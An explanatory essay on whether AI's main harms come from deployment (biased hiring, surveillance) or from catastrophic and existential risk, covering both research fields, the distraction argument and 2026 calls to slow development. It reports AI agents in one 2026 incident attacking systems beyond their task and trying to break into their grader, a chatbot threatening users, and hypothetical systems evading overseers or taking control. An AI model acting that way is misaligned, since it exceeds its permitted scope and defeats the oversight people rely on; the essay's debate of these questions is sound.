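# Are AI's risks side effects of deployment or a separate catastrophic threat?

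## What the two framings say

People who take the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) seriously disagree about which kind matters most. Some concentrate on deployment harm, which arises when someone puts an AI system to ordinary use, such as when an employer's software turns down an applicant because of her race or police arrest the wrong man after a face match. Others concentrate on catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death. Its gravest form is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A common fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, argue that the disagreement increasingly shapes which risks governments, firms and researchers work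 on.

A vendor might sell employers a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to screen job applicants. One observer asks whom it rejects unfairly. Courts are already hearing such complaints. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes personnel software, must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). One plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). General-purpose models do not all show the biases alleged in the lawsuit. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen of them paired résumés with names that suggest different races, using 24,024 pairs of postings per model. Only one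 model favored White-coded names, and it also favored male-coded names. Models that favored Black-coded names tended to favor female-coded ones. An employer therefore has to test the particular model to learn which applicants it disadvantages.

Another observer looks at the same model and asks what it, or its successors, could do. A model that reads résumés can usually read program code too, and might find security holes in it. The hiring task is incidental to this observer. Removing all of the model's bias would leave its abilities unchanged.

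The question about rejected applicants belongs to the deployment framing, which holds that AI's main harms come from how people build, sell and use systems, and depend heavily on the institutions around the software. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) directs policymakers to bureaucracy, human labor, social conventions and power. An essay from the Knight Institute at Columbia University likewise argues that harms "are in the world" rather than, or as well as, in the capabilities of models. It draws an analogy with Hurricane Katrina, where the broken levee drew the attention and a $14.5 billion flood control system followed. But weakened public services and decaying infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, and a better levee would not fix those problems. Similarly, a better model does little for a rejected applicant if nobody at the company is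 responsible for checking the model's decisions.

The question about successors belongs to the catastrophe framing, which treats advanced AI as a distinct threat of mass death or permanent loss of human control, and other harms as secondary. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarizes the usual argument. As systems become more capable, they also become more agentic, meaning that they take long sequences of actions toward a goal without supervision. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intended, and some systems in experiments have already learned the wrong ones. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so systems with quite different goals could all compete with people for resources. Even if no system pursues the wrong goals, a person could cause a catastrophe by using a capable one to make a biological weapon or attack computer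 networks.

### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments between the two sides tend to run three questions together:

- The causal question: does harm come from the use of a system or from its capability?
- The priority question: which harm should get money, staff and attention first?
- The institutional question: do both kinds of harm belong under the same rules and the same bodies?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", but in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) they accept that it adds to the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks, and they do not expect a smooth transition. They look for the remedy mostly outside the model, in security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids and in better screening of synthetic biology orders,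 all delivered through ordinary policymaking. They oppose "extraordinary" intervention, meaning measures that restrict activity before any harm has appeared, burden toolmakers instead of attackers, or bypass normal democratic procedure. Their reason is partly that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only months, so limits on release gain little time.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* combines the two framings differently. It accepts that extreme risks are possible but argues that researchers have limited resources and should deal with more urgent harms first. This argument about priority does not depend on any view about whether capability is dangerous.

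A use-based rule applies because of what a system is for, such as hiring or policing, regardless of how capable the system is. A capability threshold adds duties once a model reaches a certain level of ability, or of computing power as a proxy for it. Supporters of rules on models argue that one intervention before release can reduce the risk from many later uses, especially misuse. The Knight Institute essay recommends instead that those who deploy AI assess particular use cases and not "systemic risks". An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, takes aviation, which has both kinds of rule, as its model. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airplane before it flies, and further rules cover pilots, maintenance, passengers and landing sites.

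Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that interventions work better the more precisely policymakers can identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. This test applies under either framing. The employer or the vendor may be best placed to prevent an AI system from unfairly rejecting a job applicant, while the developer may be best placed to prevent one from helping with a biological weapon. Someone who cares equally about both harms could therefore still want separate rules for them.

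### Side effects, externalities and purposes

The phrase "side effect" describes how a harm arises, not how large it is, though calling discrimination a side effect of AI can make it sound minor. A side effect is ordinarily a by-product that nobody planned. Economists use a narrower term, externality, for a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that those responsible for the activity do not pay. For example, a job applicant rejected by a screening tool has no contract with the tool's vendor, and the vendor does not pay for her lost wages unless she wins in court.

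The concept of an externality fits catastrophe at least as well as it fits the side effects of deployment. Kolt (2024) observes that leading AI labs are under pressure to outpace their competitors whatever the consequences for society, and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their technology causes. No company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and extinction would be the largest possible externality.

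AI safety researchers themselves use the phrase "side effects." "Negative side effects" is the first of five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that turned philosophical worries into a technical agenda. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect this problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that uses up everything, including people, to make paperclips. Human extinction in that scenario is a side effect in the strictest sense, because making paperclips is the machine's only goal.

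A side effect can also be foreseen. In a comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, one reader applied a legal scale of culpability: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident. A vendor who knows that a tool screens out older applicants and sells it anyway is acting with oblique intent.

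Surveillance fits the label "side effect" worst, because an agency that buys face recognition to follow people through a city does so deliberately. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that collects risks from earlier classifications, lists surveillance under "Malicious actors & misuse", next to disinformation. But loss of privacy can also be a by-product of AI that nobody bought for surveillance, because AI makes personal data easier to collect, pass on and sell.

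### Accident, misuse and structure

The privacy example comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized the prevailing division of AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on remedies that change one agent, such as making an engineer more careful or denying a malicious user access. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if that agent behaved differently. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes people's environment and incentives, and how incentives in turn shape the technology. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the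 slide.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilize either quickly and completely or not at all. On this view, the timetables contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

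Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an accident. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would compare poorly with competitors' cars and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit.

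Discrimination and extinction can each come about by all of these routes:

| Harm | Accident | Misuse | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | A model picks up a bias from its training data that nobody wanted | An employer uses the model to keep a group out | Cost pressure leads many employers to adopt the same cheap screening, and past inequality carries over into all their decisions |
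| Extinction or permanent loss of control | An advanced system pursues a goal its developers did not intend | Someone uses a model to create a pandemic | Competition pushes companies and states to hand over more and more control to AI systems |

Nuclear deterrence illustrates how indirect a structural route to harm can be. Deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, even defensively minded governments would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed might involve no AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.

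*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* cautions that structure is a perspective on risk rather than a third category of it, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The Uber crash, for example, resulted partly from incompetence and partly from incentives. All this makes it hard to pair deployment harm neatly with "use" and catastrophe with "capability". Some theorists go further and hold that ordinary harms could accumulate into a catastrophe.

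### Two research fields

Each framing roughly corresponds to an academic field. AI ethics studies harm to people and groups from AI systems, including discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. Roytburg and Miller say it draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, date from 2018. AI safety studies how to keep capable AI systems from causing harm. Roytburg and Miller trace it to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about machines more intelligent than people, and then to the 2016 agenda. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to suspect that it has the wrong objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests the objective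 served.

Researchers in the two fields seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The separation is probably weaker than these figures suggest. The classification relied on keywords, and by that measure about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

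Of the 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected, 95.4% neither engaged in substance with the other field nor combined its concerns with their own. A language model classified the papers, and the researchers checked 272 by hand. Their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial only after they read its reasons and revised some of their own scores. The boundaries between the rarer categories are therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would overturn the main finding. Outright rejection of the other field's framing was also rare, though more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). One common reason for rejection is the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on existential risk takes attention and resources away from present harms.

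### What counts as "AI safety"

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety, and where the field's boundaries are drawn affects who gets grants and which experts policymakers consult. Many define the field in terms of catastrophe from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this is a mistake. They count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, whatever the scale of the harm. They think a definition should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and should help to reduce harm.

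Critics of the catastrophe definition argue that it explains the field poorly, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models. Research on robustness, or on interpretability (the study of how a model turns inputs into outputs), has no deep connection to catastrophe in particular, so the definition would exclude much of the field's core. It also obscures the causes that catastrophic and lesser harms share. For example, the text in a language model's training data can lead it to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions.

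On reducing harm, they compare imaginary research communities. One ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent. Another considers only future catastrophe, so it rules out some projects and experts without weighing them. It also rewards researchers who are willing to claim that results from today's models will apply to later ones, even though that claim is separate from the quality of the experiment. Its focus on catastrophe lets companies talk about safety while they resist effective regulation.

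Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophe by arguing that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it does not. This reply assumes a community that can rank projects on their merits. But the two sides disagree about how to compare a measured gap in hiring with an uncertain chance of extinction, and a broader name does not give them a shared way to do so. The reply does show that a definition is a poor way to settle which work should take priority.

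Other critics worry that "safety" has become too broad. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one without unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Systemic injustice and existential risk both extend that definition. Engineers have always counted deaths, but existential risk also covers the loss of human agency. Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the expansion is progress on balance. It can push developers to state which harms they have considered, but it has also made the field more fractious. They quote John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's institute for AI ethics, who complained that the declaration from a 2023 AI summit stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point by asking readers to imagine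 the American workplace safety agency policing job discrimination as well.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition leaves out work that isn't aimed at reducing harm, such as research on who may legitimately hold power, or on justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Research that makes a hiring model reject fewer people unfairly would count as AI safety, but research on whether a rejected applicant has a right to an explanation might not.

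## Warnings of extinction in 2023 and 2026, and the objection that they distract

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement declaring that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, scholars from other fields and executives of the major AI companies. The statement gives no probability of extinction and makes no proposal for reducing the risk. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) reports that many signatories feared people might build powerful systems they could not control, in this decade or later ones. Brauner and Chan had volunteered to help write the statement and collect signatures.

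The statement does not compare extinction with discrimination or surveillance, but some people who warned of extinction did. Max Tegmark cofounded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in spring 2023. When asked that year about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that extinction was not very distant and that after it "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers when an interviewer asked him about the harms of language models that the researcher Timnit Gebru had described. He called the possibility that much smarter machines would replace people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

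Silva (2026) quotes both remarks in *Whose Safety?* as examples of a ranking that depends on who gets to define catastrophe. Tegmark's remark is true of any cause of extinction, including an asteroid, so it can't be used to rank risks without an estimate of how likely each one is. Hinton's remark is a judgment about the size of the harm to "humanity", and Silva objects to using humanity as the unit. Following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, she argues that Western thinkers have treated one kind of person as representing all of humanity, and that anti-Blackness, which served to justify slavery and colonialism, has itself been catastrophic.

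To see whether research reflects this ranking, Silva used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 AI safety papers, eight mentioned race. That number is low partly because the models had to give each paper a single label, and the label for discrimination was "AI ethics". The labelling doesn't as easily explain why only three of the 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their label, described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

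### The replies of 2023

Critics answered the extinction statement within weeks. In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors complained that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations to develop AI, including for weapons, and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. In an essay that August, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender named wrongful arrests and expanding surveillance among the real dangers. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, had said in May that the main risk lay in the corporations that control AI.

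Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the most detailed case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Three of them are academics who work on AI or neuroscience, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. They think a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost any mental task, could cause human extinction but is very unlikely to. They argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive until machines ran the entire economy. People would also see this automation coming, in their view, and could stop it at many points.

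They also argue that making extinction a global priority would take attention from other problems, such as privacy, biased decisions or the effect of AI on workers. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They do not want research on extinction to stop, but they deny that the risk belongs in the same class as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

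Richards and colleagues also claim that work on extinction can impair work on known harms, but not the other way round. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly, which might keep a dangerous system from spreading but might also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. The two aims do conflict in this example, but such conflicts can run in either direction. A law that forced companies to publish their models for transparency could help someone misuse one. And if money and attention are finite, money spent on auditing face recognition is not available for defenses against engineered viruses.

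### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. In their version, discussion of existential risk has four effects and, by having them, distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it takes attention away from present harms.

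| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Main reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and more investment in AI | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Academics, politicians and others signed the 2023 statement too, and executives in tobacco and energy gained influence while playing risks down |
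| Companies steer public discussion toward future risks | Companies react to present harms that hurt their brand, as Google did when it switched off an image generator that produced biased pictures |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

Every premise in this version is empirical, so evidence from budgets, laws and surveys could in principle confirm or refute it. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence mostly doesn't support these premises, but they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

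Some of the evidence against this objection is weak. California's laws on deepfakes show that politicians still dealt with present harms, but they don't show how much more politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Uuk, one of the authors, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which may matter to readers concerned about conflicts of interest. Survey experiments at the University of Zurich provide a better test because they compared people who had read about extinction with people who had not.

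Even if all the premises held, the conclusion would be only that attention had moved. That is a complaint only if the attention should have stayed where it was. If extinction were both likely and preventable, moving attention to it would be sensible, and few people would call the move a distraction. An argument strong enough to count against the warnings needs three premises:

- Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, so that more for extinction means less for present harms. This is empirical.
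- Public warnings of extinction do in fact move them. This is empirical too.
- Present harms have the stronger claim on them. This is a moral premise, though it depends partly on facts about how likely extinction is and what anyone can do about it.

Richards and colleagues state the moral premise behind the objection, writing that the foremost concern should be massive, unnecessary suffering of a kind that existing or imminent technology is known to cause. Much of the other criticism leaves this premise unstated, so the two sides often argue about whether the warnings have distracted people when they disagree about which harm should come first.

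### What companies gain from the warnings

Critics often also question the motives behind the warnings. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes *Nature*'s editors, who called the warnings "a magician's sleight of hand" and wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Gebru questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI and switch from praising it to warning about it. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

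The argument that the warnings distract people doesn't depend on whether they are sincere. A cynical sales pitch would distract no one if nobody believed it. Richards and colleagues think, roughly, that sincere warnings have distracted many people, since they accept that most of the researchers who raise the alarm mean it.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a motive. People who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Motives do matter when a claim rests on the speaker's word, as some claims about AI do, because only the companies can examine models they have not released. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, instead treat this access as a reason to listen. They think it reckless to ignore people who have seen those models, although they also call the warnings impossible to validate.

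Critics disagree about the companies' alleged motives. *Nature*'s editors thought talk of doomsday would weaken the case for regulation. VandeHei and Allen describe critics who think it invites regulation that would favor the largest firms. A company could want both lenient rules for its own products and strict ones for newcomers, but the two accounts imply different lobbying, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

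People in industry also disagree. Some executives signed the statement, but a Google vice president cowrote the essay against it, and Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention. A company can profit if people believe its product is immensely powerful, or if they believe it is under control. Brauner and Chan answer the charge that the statement was an industry ploy by pointing out that most signatories were academics with no job in industry. This rebuts the charge, but industry may still have benefited from the statement.

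### Do the two problems share causes?

Brauner and Chan reply to the distraction argument by denying that people must choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. They think the two dangers have causes in common. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. For example, an algorithm meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most used past spending as a measure of need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them, although nobody intended it to.

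The other cause is competition combined with limited accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, which pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to lead organizations to hand more decisions to systems that are more capable but no better understood.

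They recommend four measures that they think would help with both problems:

- Democratic oversight of computing power and data, including government monitoring of very large uses of computing power.
- Independent audits of AI developers, which have already exposed bias in face recognition and might expose attempts by a system to escape human control.
- Human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI for purposes such as lethal autonomous weapons.
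- More money for safety, transparency and research on social effects, and less for making systems smarter.

Competition is a more convincing common cause of present harms and catastrophic risks than flawed design is. Pressure to release a product early can lead a company to skip both a bias test and a test for dangerous abilities. The design failures have less in common. A hospital that notices spending is a poor measure of need can choose a better one, but that fix does little to control a system that can plan ways to evade its overseers. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on catastrophic risks.

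A critic can also agree that carelessness, haste and weak oversight lie behind both kinds of harm, but conclude that fixing them where they already do damage may be enough. Richards and colleagues end on this hope. Swoboda and colleagues examine a version of this view, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. They agree that curbing ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks, but doubt that this makes separate work on extreme scenarios unnecessary, since researchers may need to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter most. People might also have only one chance to get a superintelligence right, whereas a tax authority can in principle correct its mistakes and compensate its victims.

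They also doubt that people could rely on intervening later. A superintelligence might earn money on financial markets or persuade people to give it what it needs, so the opportunities that matter come before anybody builds it. Richards and his coauthors had earlier answered the worry about persuasion by recommending work on the manipulation that AI already makes possible.

### Price's principle

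The philosopher Huw Price treats the dispute as a problem in risk management. His principle is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He shortens this to "big bang, low bar". An emergency room admits many patients with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is so much worse than wasting a bed. A criminal court sets a high bar for conviction because it considers convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one.

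His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the seals on its booster rockets had warned that it was too cold to launch safely. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but engineers at the agency put the real figure at about 1 in 100.

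For AI, Price proposes a stricter comparison. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, and if about three a year end in a serious accident, the rate is roughly one in 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that threatens the species. The comparison leaves open whether the limit applies to each model a company trains, to each year, or to the whole future of AI, which would be different standards. But worried researchers' estimates of the risk are so far above the limit that this ambiguity hardly affects his conclusion.

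Price argues only that *Nature*'s editors could not have known enough to dismiss the possibility that AI will kill everyone, because dismissing such a risk requires far more certainty than continuing to examine it. He does not claim that this outcome is likely, and he recommends treating present and future risks together. Richards and his coauthors could accept much of this, since they support some research on extinction. Price's standard for when people may stop examining a risk does not settle how much they should spend on it or what they should take the money from.

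It also invites an objection known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens a disaster so large that handing it over seems the better bet, even if the disaster is very unlikely. If a large enough threat always justified giving in, anyone could forbid anything by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price answers that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. Price also argues that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster "are very far from tiny".

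The second part of his answer depends on those claims, which people who regard AI as a normal technology do not accept. Swoboda and colleagues observe that leading experts disagree so widely that at least one group must be badly wrong. Richards and colleagues make a related objection that depends on infinity. They compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, in which any chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything on Earth, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. But the number of people alive, about eight billion, is finite, so their deaths can go into an ordinary calculation.

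### What a calculation of expected deaths can settle

Suppose AI has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. Multiplying the two numbers gives 8,000 expected deaths a year. In almost every year nobody would die, but this average over possible outcomes lets us compare a rare disaster with a steady toll.

| Chance of extinction in one year | Expected deaths in that year |
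|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 1 in 10 million (the airline rate, read as a yearly chance) | 800 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| About 1 in 95 (a 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly) | About 84 million |

Suppose, to take an invented figure, that AI in ordinary use kills 10,000 people a year, for example through medical errors. If the annual chance of extinction is one in a million, ordinary use causes more expected deaths, but if it is one in 100,000, extinction causes eight times as many. The two are equal at 1 in 800,000, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that finely. Informed people's estimates differ by factors of thousands, so which risk ranks higher depends almost entirely on whose estimate one uses.

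The good that more money can do also depends on how much of a problem it would prevent, not only on the problem's size. Suppose $100 million would prevent 5% of the deaths from ordinary use, or 500 a year. Spent on preventing extinction, the same sum might remove 1% of the risk. If that risk is one in a million a year, the money saves 80 expected lives a year, fewer than if it were spent on present harms. The risk would have to exceed 1 in 160,000 a year before the money did more good on extinction. If nobody knows how to lower the risk, spending on it does no good, however high the risk is. Someone can therefore believe that extinction is the greater danger and still fund work on present harms. Someone who believes present harms are greater can likewise fund work on extinction, if companies would fix most present harms anyway to protect their reputations.

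The calculation also counts only deaths, so pushing tens of thousands of Dutch families into poverty may add nothing to the total, and rejecting a job applicant because of her race adds nothing. An analyst could treat, say, a thousand wrongful accusations as equal to one death, but no measurement can determine that ratio. Many people would also reject any such ratio, because a person who has suffered discrimination has a claim against whoever is responsible, and a larger benefit to strangers does not cancel it.

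Counting deaths also omits some of the harm a catastrophe could do. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, which some philosophers consider the greater part of the loss. A permanent loss of control in which everyone survived would count as zero. So comparing expected deaths can show that a careless ranking is wrong, such as one in which any chance of extinction outweighs every other harm. A correct ranking also requires a probability, an estimate of what intervention achieves and a moral view about what to count.

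### The slowdown call of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and said he was leaving AI altogether. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

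Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. Researchers see the danger and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

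Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, which is his personal estimate and not the result of a model or study. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on overseeing advanced systems, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

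On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He writes that it had sped up progress drastically since about that summer. The second is an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the program that graded their work, and some sacrificed themselves for the group.

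Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same inclinations and greater abilities could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His position had changed within the year. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) had complained that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate of 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion and demanding extreme action that the evidence did not justify. In September he still thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he wrote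 that by 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In the calculation above, he had raised his estimate of what the extra time would achieve.

Rival executives endorsed the call almost at once. Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that progress should be slower.

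Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
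3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as it is possible to verify them.

Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thought the most feasible international agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected testing models before release to be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. ABC News also lists obstacles, including competition with China, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Donald Trump.

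In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He instead proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the most capable models. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would go further by pausing AI development and banning superintelligence.

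These demands are far more definite than the one-sentence statement of 2023, but narrower than the measures Brauner and Chan proposed that year. Brauner and Chan called for monitoring of computing power, independent audits and public money for research on social effects, all meant to help people whom AI already harms. Amodei names economic disruption among AI's serious risks and wants society to have a say in how people use the technology, but his three steps concern how quickly and carefully companies build models, and would do little for a rejected job applicant.

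### The objection in 2026

Many critics repeated the arguments of 2023 with new examples. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives really believe, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as bipartisan opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing.

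Another explanation for the timing is that Amodei wrote days after a resignation that had drawn worldwide attention. The financial evidence is also mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to make their products sound powerful. But Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the alarm, so if the warnings were a sales pitch, investors did not respond as intended. OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts.

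Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerating what AI can do could itself cause harm, because it encourages armies and hospitals to use AI before it is ready and makes people unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. This differs from the distraction argument because it could happen even if lawmakers paid as much attention to present harms as before. The argument would apply to boasts about AI as well as to warnings.

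"Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in an interview with Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. But he complains that the subject leaves no room for decisions people have to make now, such as how to encourage employers to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. He also wants more attention to possible benefits, including better tutoring and health care. His version of the distraction argument could hold even if extinction is a realistic threat, because it depends only on whether one subject is displacing others, which researchers can check.

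The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the real counterargument concerns "the framing" and not the numbers. He thinks the industry has spent years teaching the public to see its engineers as geniuses and technical progress as inevitable, so journalists now assume that the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill everyone. He cites Emily Bender, who objected in 2026 to how news outlets decide who counts as an expert.

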